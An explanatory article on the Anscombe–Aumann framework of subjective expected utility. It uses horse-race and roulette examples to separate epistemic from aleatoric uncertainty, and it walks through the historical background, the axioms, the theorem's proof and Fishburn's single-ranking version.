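# Horse races and roulette wheels: epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in the Anscombe–Aumann framework

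## Two kinds of uncertainty, and the language of choice

The Anscombe–Aumann framework is a way of describing choices whose results are uncertain. The statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann set it out in their 1963 paper "A Definition of Subjective Probability", and it has become a standard setting for mathematical decision theory. It separates uncertainty like that of a horse race, which comes with no given chances, from uncertainty like that of a roulette wheel, whose chances anyone can work out by counting the pockets.

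Two bets offer the same prize of $100. The first pays if a horse called Juniper wins this afternoon's race, and the second pays if the ball on a fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets lands on 17. The bettor knows nearly everything relevant about the wheel. Its pockets are the same size, so the chance of a 17 is 1/37, and anyone else who looks at the wheel will get the same number. The bettor may also know Juniper's past results, the jockey and the state of the ground, but be unable to work out a chance of winning from them. The bookmaker's odds don't settle the matter, since they are a price and not a measurement. Two people who have read the same form guide can disagree about Juniper's chances, and counting won't show which of them is right.

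*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing a fact, such as how many balls in an urn are red. *Aleatoric uncertainty*, from the Latin word for dice, is uncertainty about the outcome of a process one regards as random, such as a draw from an urn whose contents one knows. Some writers call it aleatory, physical or objective uncertainty.

The spin of the wheel is a clear case of aleatoric uncertainty, while the race mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Juniper may have a sore tendon that the bettor doesn't know about, but may also stumble at the start, which is more like a roll of the dice. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, treat the flip of a fair coin, a one-off horse race and the millionth digit of π as three different sorts of uncertainty, and only the digit is purely a matter of missing knowledge. The race is useful to Anscombe and Aumann only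 because nobody supplies its probabilities.

A single decision often involves both kinds of uncertainty. In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the 2011 American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Barack Obama did not know whether bin Laden was there, which was already either true or false, and called it "a 55/45 situation". He also did not know whether the raid would succeed, and the same mission, run several times, would have gone well on some nights and badly on others. More intelligence could have reduced the first uncertainty, but once someone knows how often such raids succeed, they can learn more about the second only by launching one.

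A person can also have epistemic uncertainty about an aleatoric chance. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The estimated risk over the next ten years ranged from 25% to 53%.

People seem to pick up the distinction early. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six had to catch a block, orange or green, that would come through a door of its own colour. When the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from the bag, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a single tray under the door they guessed, though they knew no more about the colour. Adults mark the difference in speech, saying "I am 90% sure" of a fact and "there's a 90% chance" of an event. This shows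 that people tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but it doesn't prove that the two deserve different treatment in a decision.

### From Poisson to Anscombe and Aumann

Probability has had two meanings for about as long as people have studied it mathematically. Gilboa and Marinacci trace both to Blaise Pascal, who in the seventeenth century worked out how to divide stakes fairly in games of chance and then applied the same reasoning to the existence of God, where there are no repeated trials from which to observe a frequency.

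The words "chance" and "probability" were first carefully separated in France around 1840. Siméon-Denis Poisson (1837, English edition 2019), in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, used "chance" for a property that an event has regardless of what anyone knows about it, and "probability" for our reason to believe that the event will happen. Poisson's example is a coin that nobody has tossed. No real coin is perfectly even, so the chance of heads is almost certainly not one half. But a person who doesn't know which way the coin is biased has no more reason to expect heads than tails, so for that person the probability is exactly one half. Tossing the coin many times changes this probability without changing the chance.

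In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, English edition 2019), Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote of the "double sense" of the word probability and called the two senses "objective" and "subjective". He also printed a letter of January 1836 in which Poisson agreed that chance and probability differ and said that he strongly insisted on the difference. Neither man kept to this distinction very well. Their translator, Oscar Sheynin, doubts that Poisson was consistent and points out that Cournot elsewhere defines probability as a ratio of chances.

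The American economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921 between "risk", where people can deduce the probabilities or read them from frequencies, and "uncertainty", where they can do neither. Knight held that people facing uncertainty form an estimate anyway, and that in a single case there is "no difference for conduct" between the measurable and the unmeasurable. He was concerned with insurance. A firm can insure against a measurable risk, so the cost of bearing it is an ordinary expense, and profit is the reward for bearing uncertainty that cannot be measured. Later writers have often credited Knight with the idea that beliefs under uncertainty have no probabilities at all, but Machina and Siniscalchi, following earlier work by Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell, reject this reading. John Maynard Keynes made the stronger claim, arguing in the same year as Knight that many probabilities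 have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot even be ranked.

In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the two senses probability₁ and probability₂. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, probability₁ is epistemic and probability₂ is a long-run relative frequency, such as the rate of lung cancer among German men under 30. Carnap saw probability₁ as the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which he considered a matter of logic rather than personal opinion.

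Anscombe and Aumann began their paper with the same distinction. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, quote the opening, in which the word "probability" has "two very different main senses", one logical and the other physical. An observer can find a physical probability from the share of successes in a run of trials. Anscombe and Aumann's paper is about the logical sense, in the personal form that describes one individual's beliefs. They used "chances" for physical probabilities, such as those of the roulette wheel, and reserved "probabilities" for degrees of belief, such as a bettor's about the horses, as Poisson did. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, adopts a similar division but doubts that it is fundamental, because any uncertainty that matters to a decision depends on what the decision maker knows.

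### States, acts and preferences

Decision theory needs only a few terms, and a small race will supply them. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, imagine three horses and a person with $1 to stake. A winning bet on the first horse returns $10, and a winning bet on the second returns $2. In net terms the person faces this table:

| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
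|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on horse 1 | +$9 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet on horse 2 | −$1 | +$1 | −$1 |
| Do not bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each column is a *state*, one complete way the matter in doubt could turn out. Exactly one state will occur, and the person cannot influence which. The entries are *prizes*, which here are sums of money but could also be good or bad health. Each row is an *act*, a rule that gives a result in every state. Gilboa and Marinacci find the same layout, described in words, in Pascal's wager, where the rows are a pious and a worldly life and the columns are God's existence and non-existence.

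A *lottery* (in full, a roulette lottery) is a list of prizes with known chances, for instance $100 with chance 1/37 and nothing with chance 36/37. An act doesn't specify chances, which is why the columns in the table above have none. Anscombe and Aumann combined the two by allowing each cell to contain a lottery, not just a prize.

A *preference* is a ranking of the available options. In the theory, it must be complete, so that the person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Choices reveal preferences, at least in principle, and the rest of the theory is built from preferences. *Utility* is a number representing how much a person values a prize. A higher number means a more valued prize, but the size of the number needs more explanation.

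### Expected utility when the chances are known

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did that work in the 1940s, for lotteries only. Suppose the possible prizes are $100, $40 and nothing, and we assign a utility of 1 to $100 and 0 to nothing. To find the utility of $40, we offer a person a choice between $40 for certain and a lottery with some chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and adjust the chance until the person is indifferent. If this happens at 0.6, the utility of $40 is 0.6.

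Now compare two lotteries. Lottery A gives $100 with chance 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Lottery B gives $40 with chance 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances:

- Lottery A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50
- Lottery B: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54

The person should choose B, even though A pays more on average ($50 against $36). The figure of 0.54 is the chance of $100 that this person considers as good as B. They regard $40 as just as good as a 0.6 chance of $100, so a 0.9 chance of $40 is as good to them as a 0.54 chance of $100 (0.9 × 0.6), which is better than the 0.5 chance that A offers.

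That argument replaced a prize in a larger lottery with something equally good, on the assumption that the swap made no difference. The *independence axiom* justifies this step. Suppose a person likes lottery B at least as much as lottery A, and must choose between two gambles on a fair coin before it is tossed. Both gambles give a third lottery C on tails. On heads, one gives A and the other gives B. Under the axiom, the person must like the gamble with B at least as much as the gamble with A. The reasoning is that both gambles give C on tails, so only heads can matter, and on heads the choice is again between A and B. The coin need not be fair, provided that the chance of C is the same in both gambles.

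If C pays nothing, the fair coin turns A into a 0.25 chance of $100, with utility 0.25, and B into a 0.45 chance of $40, with utility 0.27. Both utilities have halved, so B's is still higher.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem goes in the other direction, from preferences to utilities. If a person's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity, then there are utilities for the prizes such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Continuity is a technical condition requiring that when L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse. The choice of 0 and 1 as the utilities of the worst and best prizes is arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer, but the preferences then determine every other utility.

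### Probabilities read off from bets

None of this helps with Juniper, because the calculation needs chances and the race has none. Three writers got around this by working backwards from the bets a person accepts to the probabilities that would explain them.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician writing in the 1930s, and Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher whose essay dates from 1926, reached the idea independently. In its simplest form, someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow has a probability of 0.3 for rain. This treats money as equal in value to its amount, which is roughly right for cents and wrong for fortunes. Ramsey got around the difficulty by measuring in utilities. If a person is indifferent between a sure prize and a bet that gives one prize if an event happens and a worse prize if it does not, then the probability of the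 event is

p = (utility of the sure prize − utility of losing) / (utility of winning − utility of losing).

So if the person from the lottery example is indifferent between $40 for certain and $100 if Juniper wins, the probability that Juniper wins is (0.6 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.6. We infer this number from the person's preferences, since no one could have told it to them.

Ramsey had no given chances, such as those of a roulette wheel, from which to measure utilities, so he used a single special proposition instead. The person must not care for its own sake whether the proposition is true, and must be indifferent between "the good prize if true, the bad one if false" and the same bet with the prizes swapped. Such a person believes the proposition to degree one half, and bets on it can then be used to mark out equal steps of utility. Machina and Siniscalchi see two limits to this method. Ramsey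 assumed from the outset that people maximise expected utility, and the special proposition is in effect a fair coin.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, removed both limits in 1954. He started only from preferences among acts, and proved that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. He began by comparing bets that offer the same prize on different events, and took the event a person prefers to bet on as the one they think more likely.

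Comparisons alone, though, give only an order, not numbers. Suppose someone would rather bet on horse 1 than on horse 2, and on horse 2 than on horse 3, but would rather bet on horses 2 and 3 together than on horse 1. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 fit these preferences, but so do 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, and with three states no further bet on the same prize would decide between them. Savage addressed this by requiring infinitely many states, so that the person can divide any event into pieces as improbable as one likes and measure other events by counting pieces. A three-horse race has infinitely many states only if the theorist adds something to it, such as an endless series of coin tosses.

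Savage's theory also leaves no room for Poisson's distinction. Pawitan and Lee (2021) stress in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must use the same kind of probability for the re-election of a president and the toss of a fair coin. Anscombe and Aumann kept Poisson's distinction. They took the chances of the wheel as given and used them to measure beliefs about the race, so they needed only one state for each horse.

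## How a wheel with known chances measures belief about a race

To measure how strongly someone believes that a horse will win, Anscombe and Aumann compare a bet on the horse with a bet on the wheel for the same prize. If a person is equally happy with $100 if horse 1 wins and a 0.5 chance of $100 on the wheel, their probability for horse 1 is 0.5. This kind of matching predates Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 paper. Sarin and Wakker find it in a 1939 book by the French mathematician Émile Borel, and they name several statisticians who had already used a random device to simplify the derivation of expected utility. Anscombe and Aumann added a short set of axioms under which the numbers found by matching must behave like probabilities, so that they add up to 1 and give the value of every other bet on the same race.

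### Two rankings and the axioms that link them

The prizes are again $100, $40 and nothing, with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. A *horse lottery* gives its holder a roulette lottery that depends on which horse wins. With three horses we write it [R₁, R₂, R₃], where the holder plays R₁ if horse 1 wins, and so on. The HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares this to a bet on a horse that pays out in vouchers for a roulette table instead of cash. A sure prize counts as a lottery that pays that prize with chance 1, so an ordinary bet on horse 1, which we call the ticket on horse 1, is [$100, $0, $0].

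Anscombe and Aumann also allowed a spin of the wheel before the race, with horse lotteries as its prizes. As the decision theorist Peter Fishburn describes such a bet in *Subjective Expected Utility*, an early spin picks a horse lottery, the race picks one of its roulette lotteries, and a late spin decides the prize.

The 1963 paper assumes that a person has two separate rankings:

- The *wheel-only ranking* covers roulette lotteries on prizes. No horse appears in it.
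- The *full ranking* covers roulette lotteries whose prizes are horse lotteries.

Both rankings satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each has its own utility, u for the wheel-only ranking and U for the full one. The paper assumes a best and a worst prize, here $100 and nothing, and sets u to 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. It sets U to 1 for a horse lottery that pays $100 whichever horse wins, and to 0 for one that always pays nothing.

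So far, nothing connects the two rankings. In the full ranking, a horse lottery counts as a single prize, like a car or a holiday, and expected utility puts no condition on how its value depends on what it gives if a particular horse wins. Two further axioms add such conditions.

*Monotonicity* concerns horse lotteries that differ in only one state, such as the one where horse 2 wins. If the person's wheel-only ranking places what the first lottery gives in that state at least as high as what the second gives, the person must like the first lottery at least as much overall. So [$100, $40, $0] must be at least as good as [$100, $0, $0]. Applying this to one state after another gives the general form of the axiom, in which a horse lottery that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The axiom assumes that the person's taste for prizes doesn't depend on which horse wins,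 which critics have questioned.

Under the *reversal of order* axiom, it makes no difference to the person whether the wheel is spun before or after the race. In one arrangement, someone tosses a fair coin before the race and gives the person the ticket on horse 1 if it lands heads, or the ticket on horse 2 if it lands tails. In the other, the race comes first, and someone tosses the coin only if horse 1 or horse 2 has won, paying $100 on heads. Both arrangements give an even chance of $100 if horse 1 wins, an even chance if horse 2 wins, and no chance if horse 3 wins, so the person must be indifferent between them. More generally, an early spin that chooses among horse lotteries is as good as the single horse lottery that gives the combined chances in each state. This axiom also has critics, because a person who has seen the coin land goes into the race holding a bet on one particular horse.

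### The matching chance

The *subjective probability* of horse 1 is the known chance of $100 that the person finds exactly as good as the ticket on horse 1. In symbols,

p₁ = U[$100, $0, $0].

An early spin that gives [$100, $100, $100] with chance p and [$0, $0, $0] otherwise has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The ticket has utility p₁, so the person is indifferent between the spin and the ticket exactly when p = p₁. The ticket's utility lies between 0 and 1 by monotonicity, so a matching chance always exists, and it is unique because a larger chance of $100 is always better than a smaller one.

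In a passage that Bastianello and Vergopoulos quote, Anscombe and Aumann called their definition "constructive" because an observer can calculate the probabilities from the person's preferences. The observer might first offer a wheel chance of 0.7, which the person prefers to the ticket, and then 0.4, which the person turns down. A few more offers narrow the gap until, at 0.5, the person doesn't mind which they get. A casino wheel can't supply every chance, since 37 pockets give only multiples of 1/37. Sarin and Wakker therefore model the wheel as a random draw of a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.3 for horse 2 and 0.2 for horse 3.

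The person's attitude to risk does not affect these comparisons, because both bets pay either $100 or nothing. It can affect the prices that de Finetti's method relies on.

The wheel also lets us distinguish the two earlier sets of probabilities, which we could not tell apart by simple comparisons between bets. One set gives horse 1 a probability of 0.45 and the other gives it 0.40. A person offered a 0.42 chance of the same prize on the wheel in exchange for a ticket on horse 1 will keep the ticket if their probability for the horse is 0.45 and trade it if their probability is 0.40.

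### The theorem and its proof

Matching fixes the value of three tickets. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem extends this to every horse lottery. If both rankings satisfy expected utility, and monotonicity and reversal of order link them, then there is exactly one set of probabilities such that

U[R₁, R₂, R₃] = p₁ × u(R₁) + p₂ × u(R₂) + p₃ × u(R₃),

and the same holds for any finite number of horses.

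Consider an act that gives $100 with chance 0.4 if horse 1 wins, with chance 0.9 if horse 2 wins, and with no chance if horse 3 wins. We can write it as [0.4, 0.9, 0], listing only the chances of $100. According to the theorem its value is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.20 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.47.

The person should find this act exactly as good as a 0.47 chance on the wheel of getting $100. The proof that no other answer is possible involves dividing everything by the number of horses, a device from Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970).

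1. Break the act into three pieces, one for each horse: [0.4, 0, 0], [0, 0.9, 0] and [0, 0, 0].
2. Let an early spin choose one of the pieces, each with chance 1/3. By reversal of order, this is as good as the single act [0.4/3, 0.9/3, 0].
3. Let a different early spin give the whole act with chance 1/3 and nothing at all with chance 2/3. By reversal of order, this is also as good as [0.4/3, 0.9/3, 0].
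4. The two spins are therefore equally good. By expected utility, one third of the sum of the pieces' values equals one third of the value of the whole act. Multiply both sides by three, and the value of the act is the sum of the values of its pieces.
5. Each piece is a chance of a ticket. By reversal of order, [0.4, 0, 0] is as good as an early spin that gives the ticket on horse 1 with chance 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. In the same way [0, 0.9, 0] is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the last piece is worth 0.

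Step 2 divides by three because the chances of a spin's different outcomes can't add up to more than 1. The act's chances add up to 1.3, so one spin couldn't award the ticket on horse 1 with chance 0.4 and the ticket on horse 2 with chance 0.9.

Monotonicity extends the result to acts with other prizes. Suppose an act gives $40 with chance 2/3 if horse 1 wins. The utility of that lottery is 2/3 × 0.6, or 0.4, so the person is indifferent between it and a 0.4 chance of $100. Monotonicity lets us swap one for the other inside the act without changing the act's value. After a swap in each state, only chances of $100 remain, and the five steps apply.

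The choice of prize therefore doesn't affect the matching chance. With a prize of $40 instead of $100, the bet on horse 1 is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and so is a 0.5 chance of winning $40 on the wheel, so the matching chance is still 0.5.

We can also use the theorem to choose between the two $1 bets from the start of this example. For sums this small, we can treat utility as proportional to money. The bet on horse 1 gains $9 with probability 0.5 and loses $1 with probability 0.5, for an average gain of $4. The bet on horse 2 gains $1 with probability 0.3 and loses $1 with probability 0.7, for an average loss of 40 cents. The person should bet on horse 1, even though the theory doesn't give a "true" chance that it wins.

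### Why the three numbers sum to 1

The person in the example gave a separate answer for each of the three horses. Nobody told them to make the answers add up to 1, but the axioms require it. The table gives the chance of $100 in each state for the three tickets, and for a spin that hands out one of the tickets at random.

| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on horse 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
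| Ticket on horse 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ticket on horse 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One ticket at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The random ticket is worth the average value of the three tickets, (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3, by expected utility. It is also as good, by reversal of order, as an act that gives a one-third chance of $100 whichever horse wins, which is worth 1/3. So (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 = 1/3, and the probabilities sum to 1.

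Someone whose matching chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 must break one of the axioms, because those chances average 0.3, while a ticket picked at random gives a one-third chance of $100 in every state. This person may not be confused, though. Someone who dislikes betting on unknown chances might well value all three tickets less, and theories of ambiguity allow for this by weakening independence.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos prove the additive property in another way, using only bets on a single prize. In the example, their argument would show that the probability that horse 2 or horse 3 wins is 0.3 + 0.2. It uses two bets that depend on both the race and the toss of a fair coin. The first pays if the coin lands heads and either of the two horses wins. The second pays if the coin lands heads and horse 2 wins, or if it lands tails and horse 3 wins. Whichever horse wins, the two bets give the same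 chance of the prize, so they are equally good. The first bet is worth half the probability that horse 2 or horse 3 wins. To value the second, we can replace horse 2 with a wheel event of chance 0.3 and horse 3 with a wheel event of chance 0.2, which gives half of 0.3 plus half of 0.2. The probability that one of the two horses wins is therefore 0.5.

This proof relies on the explicit assumption that the person regards the coin and the wheel as independent of the race, which Anscombe and Aumann left implicit. If the coin were more likely to land heads when horse 3 was about to win, the bet that requires heads would be the better of the two.

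### Fishburn's version with a single ranking

Most decision theorists now use the version of the framework from Fishburn's 1970 book. Fishburn dropped the wheel-only ranking and the early spin, and kept a single ranking over horse lotteries, which later writers call *acts*. This ranking also covers roulette lotteries, because each one corresponds to a constant act, which gives the same lottery whichever horse wins.

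We mix two acts in this version by mixing their lotteries state by state. An equal mixture of [0.4, 0.9, 0] and the ticket [1, 0, 0] is the act [0.7, 0.45, 0]. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) stress that this averaging involves only the known chances, not the race.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos list the five axioms in their current form, where f, g and h are any three acts:

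- **Completeness and transitivity.** The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings are consistent with one another.
- **Continuity.** Von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixtures of lotteries also holds for mixtures of acts.
- **Independence.** The person likes f at least as much as g exactly when they like a mixture of f and h at least as much as the mixture of g and h in the same proportions.
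- **Monotonicity.** If the lottery that f gives is at least as good as the lottery that g gives in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- **Non-triviality.** The person strictly prefers some act to some other act.

A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the prizes such that the person ranks acts by expected utility. The preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. The axioms include non-triviality because a person indifferent between all acts would reveal no beliefs.

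Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom, according to *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023). *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) extends the theorem to quantum theory without assuming completeness.

Fishburn's theorem for finitely many states uses a different condition from the modern list's monotonicity axiom. If a person prefers one lottery to another when horse 1 wins, with the rest of the act unchanged, they must have the same preference when horse 2 wins. The condition does not apply to *null* states, which the person treats as impossible. With finitely many states and the other axioms, it is equivalent to monotonicity.

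The HET Website's proof shows that without this condition, the other axioms still give each act a value that is a sum of terms, one for each state. Suppose that $100 adds 5 units to the sum in state 1, 3 in state 2 and 2 in state 3. The person may think horse 1 is the most likely winner, or may simply enjoy money more when horse 1 wins, and we can't tell which from preferences alone. If the person must rank lotteries the same way in every state, every term must be a utility from a single scale multiplied by a weight for that state. The weights here are 5, 3 and 2, and dividing them by their total gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To read these weights as beliefs, we must still assume that $100 is worth the same to the person whichever horse wins, as critics have pointed out.

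### Where the reversal of order went

Reversal of order is missing from the list of five, but Fishburn's definition of a mixture contains it. The 1963 version treated a coin toss between the tickets on horses 1 and 2 and the act [0.5, 0.5, 0] as two different objects, and it needed an axiom to make them equally good. In Fishburn's version only the act exists, so the person can't prefer one arrangement to the other.

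This makes the theory shorter, but it makes the independence axiom a stronger assumption. The usual argument for independence is that when two gambles give the same thing on tails, only heads can matter. This assumes that the coin lands before anything else happens. In Fishburn's mixtures the wheel turns after the race, so the argument applies only if the timing makes no difference.

Under the 1963 axioms, the person with matching chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 could keep expected utility for early spins and reject reversal of order, which says that an early spin is as good as a late one. Or they could accept reversal of order and give up independence. Under Fishburn's axioms, they must give up independence if they keep the other axioms, so a dispute about the timing of the wheel will look like a dispute about independence.

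For someone who satisfies all five axioms, the difference between race and wheel stops mattering once the measurement is over. The 2025 lecture notes give an example of an act with three possible prizes. With the prizes and probabilities used here, it looks like this:

| | Chance of $100 | Chance of $40 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 wins (probability 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Horse 2 wins (probability 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
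| Horse 3 wins (probability 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Each entry in the bottom row is the average of the column above it, weighted by the person's probabilities for the horses. The act's expected utility is 0.27 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.6, or 0.558. A plain roulette lottery with the chances in the bottom row has the same expected utility, so only these combined chances affect the choice. The framework describes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, but expected utility treats them the same way.

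### What a finite race buys

The wheel supplies the fine divisions that Savage needed infinitely many states to get, so the mathematics is simpler. Sarin and Wakker say that the approach reached "celebrity status" because its axioms are transparent and its proofs simple. Fishburn showed that the theorem also holds for infinitely many states, but the proof is much longer and needs an extra condition on preferences.

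Anscombe and Aumann's theory saves on states but needs extra acts. In Sarin and Wakker's example, the person has only three real options, with four possible net results (+$9, +$1, $0 and −$1). The theory needs a ranking of every way of assigning these four results to the three horses, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 acts. (The article prints 81, having calculated 3⁴ instead of 4³.) Some of these are bets that no bookmaker would offer, such as one that wins $9 whichever horse comes in. The theory also requires the infinitely many acts that give a lottery over the four results in each state. *Psychological Gambles* cites Fishburn's proof for infinitely many states as evidence of how much the theory depends on having so many acts. His theorem for finitely many states is less demanding about prizes, since only two of them have to be available in every state.

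Sarin and Wakker's alternative uses no vouchers. Every bet, on the race or on the wheel, pays a definite prize, and the person needs to consider only six imaginary bets on the race. Three are bets on a single horse, to find the matching chances, and three are bets on a pair of horses, to check that those chances add up. But this version assumes as an axiom that they add up, whereas Anscombe and Aumann could derive this because their acts combine the wheel with the race.

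The other drawback is that the chances of the wheel come from outside the theory. Fishburn reports that David Krantz and his co-authors objected to this in 1971, because Savage had derived every probability from preferences and here some are given. One reply is to treat the wheel as part of the world and test the person's beliefs about it like any others. John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had done roughly this in 1964. Their random device picks a point in a square, and they require the person to be indifferent between bets on any two regions of equal area, whatever happens in the race. The person's choices then show that they regard those regions as equally likely, so the chances don't have to be specified in advance.

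## Where an unknown parameter sits in the framework

The uncertainty about Juniper's race came partly from randomness and partly from missing knowledge. The framework places both in the horse race because neither comes with given chances. The horse race and the roulette wheel therefore correspond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively, only if the theorist chooses the states so that all the randomness in the problem is on the wheel.

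Marinacci gives the example of a football match in which ties are not allowed. From the results of many past matches between the teams, a bettor puts the home team's chance of winning at 1/5 on a rainy day, 1/2 on a cloudy day and 7/10 on a sunny day. If the states are "home team wins" and "home team loses", the match is a horse race in Anscombe and Aumann's sense. If the states are instead the three kinds of weather, the weather is the horse race and the match is the roulette wheel, because a bet on the home team gives a lottery in each state, such as a 1/5 chance of winning in the rain. An expected-utility maximiser should back the home team, at equal stakes, if the probability of rain is at most two thirds of the probability of sun. The probability of cloud makes no difference, since the teams are evenly matched on a cloudy day.

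### One urn described in two ways

The chances in the football example are estimates from past matches, but with an urn we can get them by counting balls. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 25, 50 or 75 are red and the rest black. The person doesn't know which of the three numbers is correct. Someone will draw one ball, and a bet on red pays $100 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. The utilities of $100 and nothing are again 1 and 0.

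The number of red balls is an unknown *parameter*. Each of its values labels a *model*, which here is a chance of red and a chance of black. One way to describe the problem takes the compositions of the urn as the states. The table shows the chance of $100 in each:

| | 25 red | 50 red | 75 red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bet on black | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bet that 75 balls are red | 0 | 0 | 1 |

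The other way takes the colours as the states:

| | Red ball drawn | Black ball drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 |

If the states are the possible compositions of the urn, the draw serves as the roulette wheel, and the horse race is purely epistemic because the number of red balls is already fixed. If the states are instead the colours that might be drawn, every act gives a sure prize in each state, and the randomness of the draw becomes part of the horse race. The matching chance for red then combines the person's belief about the urn's contents with the chances of the draw in a single number.

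The axioms allow either description, but the choice affects what they require. A person might give up the bet on red for a 0.1 chance of $100 on a roulette wheel. If the states are compositions, the bet on red offers at least a 0.25 chance of $100 in every state. Monotonicity then requires the bet to be at least as good as a 0.25 chance on the wheel, so this person violates the axiom. If the states are colours, monotonicity requires only that the bet be no worse than nothing and no better than a sure $100, and the same person violates no axiom. Only the first table includes the information that at least 25 balls are red.

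Unlike the second table, the first can also represent a bet on the composition itself. We could include everything by making each state a pair of a composition and a colour, which gives six states with a sure prize in each. Sarin and Wakker mention a joint list of this kind for horses and wheel positions. Savage would have set up the problem this way.

Statistical theory usually takes the unknown parameter as the state. *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk* (2026) models a researcher who ranks estimation methods. Each method corresponds to an act that gives a lottery over estimation errors for each sample size and parameter value. Random sampling takes the place of the roulette wheel. For the urn, one crude method is to draw a ball and guess that 75 are red if it is red and 25 if it is black. The guess is right with probability 0.75 if the true number is 25 or 75, and it is always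 off by 25 if the true number is 50.

### Moving the known part onto the wheel

Marinacci, in a passage written with Pierpaolo Battigalli, derives Anscombe–Aumann acts from ordinary acts that give a sure result in every state. The derivation needs each state to have two parts, s₁ and s₂, and every model the person considers possible must have the form

m(s₁, s₂) = m̃(s₁) × γ(s₂).

All the models share the known distribution γ and can differ only in m̃, the distribution of the first part.

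Composition and colour don't fit this form, because the chance of red changes with the composition. We can fix this by numbering the balls 1 to 100 and supposing that whoever filled the urn painted the first 25, 50 or 75 red. A state is then a pair (k, i), where k is the number of red balls and i is the number on the ball drawn, which gives 3 × 100 = 300 states. Each ball has a 1/100 chance of being drawn whatever its colour, so the ball's number can be the known part.

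1. In the full description, the bet on red pays $100 in state (k, i) if i is at most k, and nothing otherwise.
2. Hold k fixed and add up the chances of the winning balls. There are k of them, so the chance of $100 is k/100.
3. Repeat this for each k. The bet on red becomes the act [0.25, 0.5, 0.75] on three states.

This doesn't change the value of the bet for someone who maximises expected utility. Adding the utilities over the 100 balls in each composition, then over the three compositions, gives the same total as adding over all 300 states at once.

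We can also turn lotteries back into sure results. Marinacci does this by adding to each state a list of what every action would give in every composition. For the bet on red alone, each list has three entries, such as "win, lose, win", so there are eight possible lists. The chance of each list is the product of the chances of its entries, so "win, win, win" has a chance of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.09. With the numbered balls, the chance of three wins is 0.25, because any ball that wins with 25 red balls also wins with 50 or 75. Both versions give the act [0.25, 0.5, 0.75]. The act leaves out how results in different compositions are related, but this can't affect the prize because the urn has only one composition. Marinacci calls the expanded state space "just a formal construction" and recommends working directly with lotteries when a complete list of states would be hard to write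 down.

What the roulette wheel represents therefore depends on what the person knows. In another of Marinacci's examples, a central bank chooses an inflation target. The resulting unemployment depends on random shocks and on how the economy works. In one theory monetary policy doesn't affect unemployment, and in another it may. If the bank knows the distribution of the shocks, as economists who assume rational expectations commonly suppose, each target is an Anscombe–Aumann act. The theories are the states, and the target gives a lottery over unemployment and inflation in each one. If the bank doesn't know the distribution, γ is no longer the same in every model, and each state has to specify both a theory and a distribution of shocks.

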